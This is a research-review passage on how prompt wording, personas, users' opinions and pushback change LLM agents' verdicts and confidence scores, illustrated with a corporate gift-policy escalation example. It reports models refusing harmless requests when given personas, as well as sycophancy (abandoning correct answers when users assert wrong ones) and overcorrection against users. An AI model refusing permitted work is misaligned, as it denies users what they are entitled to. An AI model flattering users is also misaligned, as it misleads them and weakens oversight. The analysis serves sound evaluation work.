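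In an insurance case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom argued that models can predict how ordinary people use a word because they train on everything from novels to comment threads. Purushothama and colleagues doubt this because a model may mostly repeat what people write about words in dictionaries and forums, which can differ from how people use those words.

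When a model's answer depends on wording, whoever words the question can influence the answer. This undermines the hope that a model might reduce the role of a judge's own choices, an attraction that Pruss and Allen describe and then criticize in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which a party rewords the question until the model gives the answer that party wants.

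Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) raise two objections in *Generative Misinterpretation*. They argue that the method may not be consistent and reproducible enough for high-stakes use, and that even a perfectly consistent answer may not measure what is legally relevant. They add that no experiment can test whether it does, because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth.

Arbel and Hoffman answer the second objection by creating a ground truth. They hid a negotiated term from a real contract, described a situation where it would matter, and asked readers to predict the term. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. The models were right 88% of the time. They were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% accurate when the parties had chosen something unusual.

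This impressive result shows that a model can extract more from a document than most readers do, but it applies only partly to rule conflicts. A contract's terms come from one bargain, so the visible terms help a model infer the hidden one. The handbook and the anti-bribery policy came from different people at different times, and perhaps nobody decided which should govern a $180 gift. Models also did worst on unusual terms, and a company's unusual rules are the ones it most needs the agent to get right.

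Arbel and Hoffman also point out that different models, prompted in different ways, kept returning the same answer, but agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement among people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models and people on 25 questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers broadly matched people's but varied less and leaned toward governments and corporations. If a company asks three models about "public body" and gets the same answer each time, the agreement may reflect a tendency the models share.

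Models may also be poor at recognizing ambiguous text. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the disputed text in eight appeals was ambiguous. The model disagreed with the court half the time, though eight cases are too few to conclude much.

### Are people any steadier?

People give inconsistent answers too. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, point out that researchers have largely assumed, without testing it, that only models are sensitive to prompts. The insurance experiment can't show whether this is true, because Waldon and colleagues gave people only one version of the question about whether the claim was covered. The moral dilemmas are better evidence because people and models answered the same items with the question reversed, and only the models leaned toward "no".

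Arbel and Hoffman argue that the models in Choi's study varied less than his human respondents did. In a survey of everyday meanings, such as whether a taco is a sandwich, they calculate that a typical respondent was 21–23 percentage points from the average human answer. GPT-4.1 was 19.7 points away, Claude Opus 4.1 was 22.9 and the third model was 24.1. On this measure, the models were about as close to the average human answer as individual people were.

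The comparison is also unsuitable as an escalation trigger, because it measures how far a respondent's answer is from most people's, not how much it changes with the wording. Someone who insists that a taco is a sandwich disagrees with most people but may give the same answer however the question is worded.

Models have done better than people at ignoring at least one irrelevant detail. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated war crimes appeal. The defendant was either remorseful or contemptuous of the court, a difference the original researchers considered legally irrelevant. The precedent supported either affirming or reversing the conviction. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations.

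GPT-4o followed the precedent, and the defendant's character did not significantly affect its decisions. When the precedent favored affirming the sympathetic defendant's conviction, GPT-4o affirmed in every case, law students in about 90% of cases, and the judges in about 40%. An earlier version of the paper reports that prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the human judges did not work.

*Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports a similar experiment on an accident case, varying the court, the place of the accident and which party was sympathetic. In every condition, GPT followed the law at least as often as judges did. Sympathy swayed neither GPT nor the judges this time, so its effect on judges in the war crimes case may not be general.

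These results are good evidence that a model can ignore an emotional detail when the law clearly favors one outcome. An expense agent might likewise disregard a manager's remark that the hospital treats sick children. However, each war crimes appeal came with only one precedent, so the materials did not include conflicting precedents, which would have been closer to a rule conflict.

The war crimes experiment also never varied the question. GPT-4o's instructions always named "affirm" before "reverse", and when the precedent favored reversal, the model affirmed somewhat more often than the students did. That difference could be due to chance, a reluctance to overturn a lower court, or the order of the options. Posner and Saran could have checked for an order effect by swapping the two words.

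## Does stated confidence change when the answer does not?

A rewording that doesn't change the agent's verdict can still change what the agent does by moving its confidence across the threshold. To isolate this effect, researchers have to hold the case and the answer fixed and compare only the stated confidence.

### Three measures

Xia and colleagues did this for ten ways of estimating confidence, including verbalized confidence, P(True), the token probability of the answer, and several probes. They used 11 models, from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to GPT-4o, and 1,000 questions from each of four factual question sets.

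Their first measure, robustness, is the steadiness of a score when the instruction changes. Each model answered every question under ten instructions, such as "answer the question with minimal words". The researchers kept only the instructions that produced the same answer as the default one, and calculated the standard deviation of the confidence scores:

$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SD}_m(c_{i,m})$$

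Here $c_{i,m}$ is the confidence on question $i$ under instruction $m$, and $N$ is the number of questions. A score that never changes has a robustness of 1.

Stability applies the same formula to differently worded answers. The model answers ten times under one instruction, with some randomness, and the researchers take the largest group of answers that share a meaning. For example, the model should give "concave" and "concave lens" the same confidence.

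Sensitivity checks that confidence does move when the meaning changes. It compares the largest group of equivalent answers, $A$, with the smallest, $B$:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| D(A_i, B_i) - D(A_i, A_i) \right|$$

$D$ is the average gap in confidence between an answer from one group and an answer from the other. Suppose eight of ten samples answer "not allowed" to the gift question with 90% confidence, and two answer "allowed" with 85%. Stability is then a perfect 1, but sensitivity is only 0.05. If the two "allowed" answers had 20% confidence instead, sensitivity would be 0.70.

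### A good score that ignores the answer

The usual tests of a confidence score don't require any sensitivity, as the simulated score described earlier shows. It separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well because most right answers come from easy questions and most wrong ones from hard questions. Each question's difficulty is drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the score $p$ is one minus that difficulty, which is also the chance that an answer is right. Among right answers, $p$ has density $2p$, and the share of wrong answers that score below $p$ is $2p - p^2$. A random right answer therefore outscores a random wrong one with probability

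$$\int_0^1 2p\,(2p - p^2)\,dp = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

Its sensitivity is nevertheless zero, and the real methods have some of the same problem. These are averages over the four question sets for five of the ten:

| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| P(True) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
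| Probe at the end of the answer | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last probe reads the model's internal state before there is an answer, so its sensitivity to the answer must be zero. It still had the best average rank across the new and traditional measures. That ranking can be reasonable for an escalation trigger, since an agent can use an estimate of a case's difficulty to decide when to ask for help. But the estimate can't help it choose between two contradictory verdicts.

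Verbalized confidence is very steady, but it also hardly changes when the answer does. That could be reasonable if the competing answers were all wrong, since two wrong answers may deserve the same low score. Xia and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where one answer was right and the other wrong. P(True) was more sensitive to a change of answer in those cases than in the rest (0.35 against 0.23), as was the probe at the end of the answer (0.27 against 0.17). The sensitivity of verbalized confidence barely differed (0.089 against 0.084).

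Sensitivity also doesn't measure whether the model is more confident in the right answer. When asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama 70B gave 100% confidence to "convex", which is wrong, and 0% to "concave", which is right, yet it got a perfect sensitivity score of 1.

Larger models did only mildly better on the three measures. GPT-4o's verbalized confidence had a sensitivity of 0.11, about half that of its P(True).

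### Asking for the number differently

In those results, the request for confidence never changed. Xia and colleagues then tested seven versions of it for verbalized confidence. Some asked for a number from 0 to 1, a number from 0 to 10 or a percentage, some replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Average robustness was 0.913, compared with 0.986 when only the instruction for answering changed, so the average standard deviation was about 0.087 instead of 0.014.

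The earlier invented example had a mean confidence of 0.82, a threshold of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and about 12% of wordings triggered escalation. If the standard deviation were 0.087, the threshold would be 0.07/0.087 ≈ 0.80 standard deviations below the mean, and about 21% of wordings would trigger escalation. If it were 0.014, the threshold would be five standard deviations below the mean, and almost none would.

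The 21% estimate depends on the assumptions that confidence follows a normal distribution, that this case has the average spread, and that the spread on factual questions carries over to rule conflicts. The first assumption is clearly false for verbalized confidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that each of six models gave one of its three most common numbers in 78–92% of its answers. Without a normal distribution, the share of escalations could be anywhere from zero to about 61%, given a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.087. For example, a model that reports 0.75 under six of ten wordings and 0.93 under the other four never escalates. If it reports 0.74 instead of 0.75, it escalates under those six.

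The average also hides large differences between questions. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the same name for the element with the symbol Ti under all ten instructions, but reported 100% confidence under five and 0% under the other five.

Two features of the method distort the figures. Part of the 0.087 comes from translating phrases into numbers, since "almost certain" counts as 0.95. A model that always chose the top of the scale would still have a standard deviation of 0.023 across the seven requests. The 0.986 overstates robustness because it excludes instructions that changed the answer, which made up 12–36% of instructions depending on the question set. If all but one of the instructions changed the answer to a question, that question even counts as perfectly robust, because the one remaining score has no spread.

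For a company, the 21% is mainly a reason for the developer to word the confidence request carefully. The developer usually writes that request once, and employees never see it. Employees reword the case itself, which Xia and colleagues kept fixed.

Some evidence suggests that stronger models are fairly consistent. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings of the confidence request on 100 questions, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and found correlations of 0.84–0.88 between the scores. However, correlation doesn't measure whether one wording produces higher scores overall. If a new wording added ten points to every score, the correlation would be perfect, but many cases could cross the threshold.

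The scale used to report confidence also matters. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones relative to a model's skill at the task, with 1 as the ideal. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 on the usual 0–100 scale and 0.95 on a 0–20 scale. On a 60–100 scale, its score fell to 0.69 because the model kept giving numbers near the top instead of using the whole range.

A preference for a few numbers also makes thresholds behave in jumps. On the scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.2 reported exactly 95 on 42% of questions. Raising the threshold from 95 to 96 would therefore send another 42% of cases to a person. (Only 85% of the answers it rated at 95 were right.)

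### The text around the answer

Token probability avoids the problem of how to ask for a number, but it depends on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had given to factual questions and measured each one's probability in different contexts. The probability averaged 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

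The order of the scores also changed. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one rose from 57% after the bare question to 76% in the original prompt, so a developer couldn't fix the difference just by moving the threshold. Kim and Kang recommend setting the threshold in the context where the agent will use the score. That advice rules out choosing a threshold in a short test prompt for an agent that will be deployed with a long policy prompt.

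Kim and Kang also gave the models ready-made answers and asked how likely each was to be right. On trivia questions with several accepted answers, switching from one correct form to another raised stated confidence by 11 points on average. Switching from another model's plausible wrong answer to the right one raised it by only 6. Wording thus affected confidence more than correctness did, at least in these models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models still took some account of the answer, since they gave answers of the wrong kind an average confidence of only 18%.

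A model's confidence can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer either in the model's reply or in the user's message. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own.

### Inflated or unreadable numbers

Stated confidence that stays steady can also be far too high. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models on five benchmarks, with five wordings of each task. On the hardest benchmark, whose questions have ten options, the five main models were right 16–29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 60–78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25–60 points above the token probability of the same answers.

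All five models were still overconfident when the researchers asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, and for four of them the gap changed by less than ten points. On the easier benchmarks, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse, so the extreme gap may occur only on questions that are too hard for the model.

In some conditions, the replies often contained no usable confidence score. Under one ordinary wording of the task, software could read a score in only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies about the sentiment of movie reviews and 0.6% of its replies about news topics. The other wordings asked for confidence in exactly the same way, and software could usually read a score in more than 80% of those replies. The researchers limited replies to eight tokens, which may have cut off some scores, but a company's software could easily have a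 similar limit.

If the developer's code treats a missing number as low confidence, a harmless edit to the task prompt could send nearly every case to Compliance. If the code instead skips the check when the number is missing, the agent could act on every case.

Measuring confidence by token probability involves a similar choice about whether to rescale the probabilities of the answer options so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to "not allowed", 0.10 to "allowed" and 0.60 to words that might open a sentence, such as "The". The raw confidence in "not allowed" is 0.30, but rescaling raises it to 0.75. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that this choice changed the calibration error by 15 points on average, though the model and its output were the same.

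### Where the inflated number comes from

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the internal components that produce inflated confidence. They had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced only that answer in the conversation with the right one, then traced which components accounted for the change in the model's preference for high numbers over low ones.

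The components were mostly in the middle and later layers, and were largely the same across three sets of questions. Reducing the activity that pushed confidence up cut the calibration error on one set from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama, which is good evidence that the components help cause the inflation. An ordinary statistical correction, fitted to labelled examples, brought Llama's error on that set below 0.01, so reducing the activity isn't necessarily the best remedy.

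The researchers then tested whether these components respond to the truth of an answer. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had wrongly answered "architect". They tried four kinds of replacement answer on Qwen:

| Replacement | Example | Average drop in preference for high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | 8.5 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | 8.2 |
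| Plausible wrong answer | priest | 7.7 |
| Unrelated answer | board game | 8.7 |

Replacing the model's answer with the truth lowered its confidence about as much as replacing it with nonsense. The drops are on the model's internal scale, not in percentage points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident "in what it said, not in what is true".

That conclusion does not hold for stated confidence in general. The researchers identified the components using only wrong answers where substituting the truth sharply lowered confidence. For other wrong answers, substituting the truth raised confidence, and a completely different set of leading components was responsible in those cases.

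They also asked for confidence using three other wordings, and six to eight of the ten most important components were the same. The average drop varied much more, from 3.4 to 10.6, compared with 7.1 for the original wording. The mechanism therefore seems fairly general, but the strength of its effect depends on the wording.

Kumaran reached a similar conclusion using a different method. He statistically removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, but it was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

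### Steady for the right reason

A confidence score can stay steady because it reflects the case or because the model gives similar scores regardless of the case. To find out which, a developer can fill in the verdict "allowed" for the gift case, ask the model for its confidence, and then repeat this with "not allowed". Exactly one verdict is right, so the two scores should add up to about 100%. Scores of 85% and 15% would show a clear preference, and 50% for each would be sensible if the case could go either way. If both scores were 85%, they would be a poor guide to which verdict is right. The developer should put both verdicts in the model's own reply, since models tend to rate their own answers more highly than a user's.

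A score can pass this check and still be consistently wrong. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked models the same factual questions in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and settings. Some answers were wrong every time, and the models never expressed uncertainty about them.

These experiments used questions with known answers and mostly small or older models, so their exact figures may not apply to a current agent facing a rule conflict. Stated confidence could well be less steady in rule conflicts. If a model's stated confidence is 95% or 100% on most factual questions, it has little room to rise, but a stated confidence of 75% on a disputed rule can move either way. Choi's reworded contract disputes are closer to rule conflicts, but the verdict sometimes changed too, so they don't isolate changes in confidence.

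## Does it matter what role the model is given or what the user already believes?

A model's assigned role and the user's stated belief can change while the rules, the question and the request for a confidence score stay the same. One company tells its agent that it is a compliance reviewer, and another calls it an assistant to the sales team. One manager asks whether the $180 gift needs approval from Compliance, and another writes, "I'm fairly sure the handbook covers this." These differences don't affect whether the hospital is a public body.

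### When a role should matter

Some roles change what the model is supposed to do. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) had two models summarize 200 Swiss court cases in different legal roles. Its prompts followed Swiss practice, in which prosecutors must weigh evidence for both sides, while defense attorneys stress whatever helps the client. Summaries written in the role of a plaintiff's attorney scored clearly higher for bias than the baseline summaries. An attorney's account of a case ought to favor the client, so this bias isn't a fault.

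In the gift example, a role could legitimately change what the agent may approve and how much doubt the company will tolerate before a person gets involved, but it shouldn't change the agent's view of the facts.

A developer can therefore test the agent by asking it two questions under each role. Its verdict and confidence on "Is this hospital a public body?" should stay the same across roles, but its answer to "May you approve this gift?" may change. A company that wants a more cautious reviewer can raise the threshold from 75% to 90%, which is more predictable than relying on a job title.

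### What assigned roles do

Personas do shift verdicts, but not in a consistent direction. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), models judged moral dilemmas told by a narrator, with and without an assigned persona. GPT-4o tended to blame the narrator more when it had a persona, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B moved the other way. The closest evidence on company policy is the return-request experiment by Borkakoty and colleagues, where "direct" agents refused refunds somewhat more often than "very helpful" ones. (A prompt that assigns two opposing personas at once creates a conflict of its own, as *Silent Arbitration* showed.)

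Personas can also stop a model from answering. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models 15 personas that differed in gender, race, religion or disability. The models had to rate how offensive or polite a text was, or decide whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers varied the wording of the prompt in nine ways and counted false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request.

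On the offensiveness task, models with personas refused 15% of the time on average, compared with 6% on politeness and 1% on the logical task. For some models, the persona caused nearly all of the refusals. Gemma 2 9B, for example, refused 13% of the offensiveness requests with a persona and almost none without one. Qwen2.5-32B never refused on any task. Refusals fell sharply in newer Llama models but rose in newer Gemma models. The researchers conclude that earlier work overestimated persona effects, since the choice of model and task mattered more.

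In the war crimes experiment, Posner and Saran told GPT-4o in the system prompt that it was an appeals judge. It had that role in all 100 runs of the main experiment, so those runs can't show whether the role made a difference.

These persona studies recorded verdicts, ratings or refusals but not confidence. They therefore can't show whether a trigger would have escalated the changed verdicts anyway, or whether a persona moved confidence across the threshold when the verdict stayed the same.

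### Who is asking

A user's job can matter even when the user expresses no opinion. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, ran 12,000 conversations with GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In the first four messages, the user talked about their work in one of 20 professions, such as judge, debt collector or community organizer. In the fifth, the user asked how wrong one of ten acts was, from 0 to 100. The researchers ran every combination of model, profession and act 30 times.

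GPT-4.1-mini's average rating of "breaking the law" differed by 36 points between the professions with the most lenient and the harshest ratings. Gemini's differed by 22 points. Debt collectors and casino pit bosses tended to get harsher ratings, and community organizers got more lenient ones. Profession accounted for 62% of the variation in GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of this act and 31% of the variation in Gemini's. Chance alone would produce about 3%. Gemini's ratings of killing averaged 99.5 and barely changed.

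These numbers probably overstate the effect of profession. Each profession came with its own four messages, so the wording changed too. A second set of messages for each profession would show how much of the difference came from wording. The models also rated bare phrases, with no facts to weigh, and GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law as worse than killing for some professions. The researchers couldn't measure a neutral baseline, because both models guessed a profession even after a generic opening.

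Still, the direction of the effect is worrying in the gift case. An agent might judge the rule more leniently if it knows the request comes from sales than if the same request came from the audit team. Fourie and colleagues recorded only ratings, so their experiment can't show whether the models' confidence also changed.

### Right opinions and wrong ones

A manager who writes "I'm fairly sure the handbook covers this" gives the agent an opinion as well as a question. Following that opinion can help or hurt, depending on whether the manager is right. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) separated these effects using about 42,000 factual questions and 14 open models. Each model answered every question without a user opinion, with a correct one, and with an incorrect one. The opinions came in 21 framings, such as "I am very sure that the answer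 is X".

| User's opinion | Model's answer without it | What the model does | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Drops the right answer | 19.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Finds the right answer anyway | 9.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the right answer | 52.8% |
| Right | Right | Drops the right answer anyway | 4.5% |

The models' average accuracy was 57% when the user gave no opinion. At the rates in the table, a right opinion would raise it to about 77% and a wrong one would lower it to about 50%, so user opinions would improve accuracy overall if they were right more than about a quarter of the time. That is a low threshold for trivia, but it is less reassuring when a user, such as a manager with a gift to send, wants a particular answer, because their opinion may then reflect what they hope is true.

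The most damaging framing was "We think the answer is X," followed by a question about what "we" think. When the opinion was wrong, accuracy fell from 57% to 28%. The next most damaging framing, which attributed the opinion to an expert in the area, lowered accuracy by 16 points. Seo and colleagues caution that "we" may change the task, since the model could take it as a request to continue a position it already shares. Employees do write this way about their company's rules, though, so a message that begins "We think the handbook covers this" is worth testing.

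Larger models gave up correct answers less often when the user was wrong, but they were no better at correcting their own mistakes. Most of the improvement came between 1 and 10 billion parameters.

This study did measure confidence, as the average log probability of the words in the answer. On the hardest questions, a wrong opinion raised it almost as much as a right one (0.062 compared with 0.076). On the easiest questions, neither changed it much. A rise of 0.062 multiplies the probability of a one-word answer by about 1.06, which would take it from 72% to nearly 77% and past a threshold of 75%. Hard questions are also the ones on which a company most wants the trigger to work.

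The main breakdown of confidence leaves out the most important case, where a wrong opinion makes a model give up a right answer. If confidence drops when this happens, a trigger based on low confidence would catch many of these errors. The researchers also didn't ask the models to state their confidence.

### Claims of expertise and authority

Claims about the user's standing had little effect. Accuracy varied by at most two points whether the user claimed to be an expert in the area, an expert in something else or no expert at all. It also varied by at most two points between users who said they would evaluate the response and users who said they always trust AI. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tested each claimed level of expertise with both first-person and third-person wording. According to Seo and colleagues' summary, opinions could override the models' knowledge regardless of the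 expertise claimed, and first-person wording had the stronger effect.

Seo and colleagues point out that studies with larger authority effects often used questions open to dispute, while their own questions had a single verifiable answer. Rule conflicts are open to dispute, so the null result may not apply to them. The result also covers only the user's own claims. Attributing an opinion to someone else was among the more influential kinds of framing, which suggests that "someone in Legal said this is fine" could sway an agent more than "I know these rules well".

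The head of Compliance has rank within a company, unlike an evaluator or a self-described expert, so their view may settle the matter. The agent should look up that rank in the company's directory, since anyone can type a job title into a message.

### How sure the user sounds

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested opinions on questions with no agreed answer. Six models judged moral conflicts from Reddit, chose the better of two responses to a question, and answered yes-or-no debate questions, with 500 items of each type. The researchers added a nudge to each item, such as "I'm certain" followed by a view, and a matching nudge in the opposite direction. Their score compares the two:

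$$S = \log_{10}\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{nudged toward yes})+\tau}{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{nudged away from yes})+\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and "yes" stands for the reference answer. If a model answers "yes" to 60% of items when the user nudges it toward that answer and 30% when the user nudges it away, $S$ is about 0.30. A model whose rate of "yes" answers doesn't change scores zero, and one whose rate shifts in the opposite direction to the nudge scores below zero.

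On the moral conflicts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. A score of 0.13 means the reference verdict was about 1.3 times as likely with a nudge toward it as with a nudge away, and a score of 0.52 means it was about 3.3 times as likely. Scores generally rose as the user sounded more certain, and commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the strongest effect. Seo and colleagues found a similar pattern on factual questions, where an unsure user was the least persuasive.

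The highest scores are misleading. Mistral scored 5.97 with one framing of the choice between two responses, which would mean a ratio of over 900,000. A ratio that large is possible only because $\tau$ is one in a million and the model almost never chose the reference answer when nudged away from it. The nudge was effective, but the size of the score mostly reflects the choice of $\tau$, and it inflates Mistral's average of 1.35 on this task.

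The models answered with a single token, so the researchers could in principle have recorded its probability as a measure of confidence, but their results cover only the answers. Two models could therefore get the same score even if one was almost evenly split between answers and the other switched answers with complete confidence.

### Asking instead of telling

If stated opinions make a model more sycophantic, an agent could remove them before it answers. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships and health as ten statements, some for and some against. The statements varied in whether the speaker was "I" or "the user" and whether the speaker stated the claim, believed it or was convinced of it. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all 440 questions and statements, and two models scored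 the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

Questions drew almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the scale. Part of that gap is unavoidable because a question contains no opinion to agree with. Adding "I believe" or "I am convinced" to a claim drew more sycophancy than stating the claim alone, and first-person wording drew slightly more than third-person wording.

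Dubois and colleagues attribute this to growing certainty, but a bare claim arguably sounds more certain than "I believe". The step from belief to conviction was also small, so mentioning that somebody holds the view may matter more than how firmly they hold it.

The researchers then tried several remedies. On their statistical scale, the results work out as follows:

| Remedy | Reduction in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
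|---|---|
| Telling the model not to be sycophantic | 46% |
| Having the model restate the claim as a question, then answer | 62% |
| Having another model rewrite the claim and pass on only the question | 81% |

Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced the odds by only about 21%, less than the plain instruction did in the same comparison.

In the gift example, "I'm fairly sure the handbook covers this" would become "Does the handbook cover this?" The rewriter must keep any facts in the message. If the manager had written "The trust's charter says it is privately owned, so I'm sure we're fine", the detail about the charter would be evidence and should reach the agent.

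The experiment can't show whether rewriting the question improves verdicts, because the questions had no right answers and the score also counts flattery and reluctance to disagree. A response could contain less flattery and still reach the same conclusion. Nobody measured the responding models' confidence, so it is unknown whether the rewritten question would keep a borderline case on the same side of a threshold.

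### Models that move away from the user

Some newer models have the opposite problem. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to drink coffee or tea. Each question proposed one of the options, and the models had to reply "yes" or "no". Parikh proposed each option in turn, so a model's own taste for coffee canceled out. These are the average rates of agreement for three ways of asking:

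| Neutral question | Asked neutrally | Claim ending in "right?" | Claim ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is coffee the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both options named | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with coffee? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

With the first question, 35 models agreed significantly less when the user added "right?", and eight agreed significantly more. Agreement fell by 42 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol. It rose by 16 points for the older Qwen2.5-72B. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared, so some of it came from a tendency to say "yes". The newer models' drop in agreement remained.

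The models rarely showed that resistance when the user said they had settled on an option and then asked whether it was the better choice. Agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less after "right?" but 48 points more after the stated preference. By analogy, "The handbook covers this, right?" could make such an agent less likely to agree with the manager, while "I'm fairly sure the handbook covers this. Does it?" could make it more likely to agree.

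Whether a model appears to overcorrect also depends on how the neutral question is worded. When it was "Should I go with coffee?", 81 models agreed significantly less after "right?" and none agreed significantly more. When it named both options, 14 agreed less and 12 agreed more. Comparing "maybe?" with "right?" doesn't involve the neutral question, and nearly every model agreed more after "maybe?" with all three ways of asking. This seems to contradict the finding that certainty persuades, but the other experiments mostly used statements instead of requests for confirmation. Agreeing that coffee is "maybe" better is also a weaker claim than agreeing that it is better.

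In Bhalla and Gligorić's debate questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to answer against the user's view. The tendency was slight on average (a score of −0.06) but strong for questions of the form "Isn't it certainly…?" (−0.97), where the model was about nine times as likely to say "yes" when the user leaned toward "no".

### Why overcorrection distorts a trigger

Resistance to the user can look like healthy caution. Parikh recorded only answers, and in his test a "no" could also be a refusal to choose. But if an agent measures confidence by agreement across repeated samples, any change in how often it says "yes" is a change in its confidence. Suppose that the wording of a request moves an agent's confidence in "allowed" by 30 points, and that the agent escalates unless it is at least 75% sure of either verdict:

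| Asked neutrally | Wording lowers confidence in "allowed" | Wording raises confidence in "allowed" |
|---|---|---|
| 85%: allows | 55%: escalates | 100%: allows |
| 50%: escalates | 20%: refuses | 80%: allows |
| 15%: refuses | 0%: refuses | 45%: escalates |

The worst case is the middle row, where the agent is undecided and should ask a person. Either wording makes it confident enough to act, and the two wordings lead to opposite decisions. An agent that overcorrects therefore fails in the same way as one that flatters the user.

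Overcorrection doesn't reliably lead to cautious decisions either, because the direction of the model's error depends on what the user proposes. If a manager asks "I can approve this myself, right?", the model may say "no", and the gift goes to Compliance. But it may also say "no" to a more careful manager who asks "This needs Compliance, right?", and the gift is then approved without Compliance review.

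Telling a model not to be sycophantic can make this worse. When Bhalla and Gligorić added that instruction to their debate questions, Llama 4 Scout agreed with users more, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 became more likely to disagree with them.

A longer prompt, with ten worked examples of considering what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, brought most models' scores close to zero. But it lowered Haiku's average score from −0.06 to about −0.23.

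A model could also score zero by ignoring everything its users tell it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this and argues that a remedy for sycophancy should preserve the model's ability to update. Bhalla and Gligorić checked for this problem in one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by adding evidence for or against the claim to the longer prompt. The model's answers still followed the evidence.

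## What does pushback do to the answer and to confidence?

Pushback is an objection the manager makes after the agent gives its verdict, as opposed to a view stated before the agent answers. Suppose the agent says that the $180 gift needs approval from Compliance, and the manager replies, "No, the handbook covers this." The agent can keep its verdict, adopt the manager's, or become unsure and escalate, and its confidence can rise or fall in each case.

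### From FlipFlop to current models

The FlipFlop experiment was an early large test of pushback. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had models answer a classification question, sent a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and then asked for a final answer if the reply didn't contain one. Across seven tasks, the ten models changed 46% of their answers, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports an average accuracy drop of 17%.

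The 46% figure is hard to interpret because it includes corrected mistakes as well as cases where the model merely gave in. There was also no matched control, so we don't know how many answers would have changed if the user had simply repeated the question.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, added that control. They tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories, each of which the model had to call "wrong" or "acceptable". They replayed the model's own verdict followed by one line of pushback, then replayed the same conversation with that line deleted. The difference between the two rates of changed verdicts is the effect of the pushback. These are the results for four of the models, in percentage points:

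| Model | User states the opposite verdict | User doubts the verdict without giving another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

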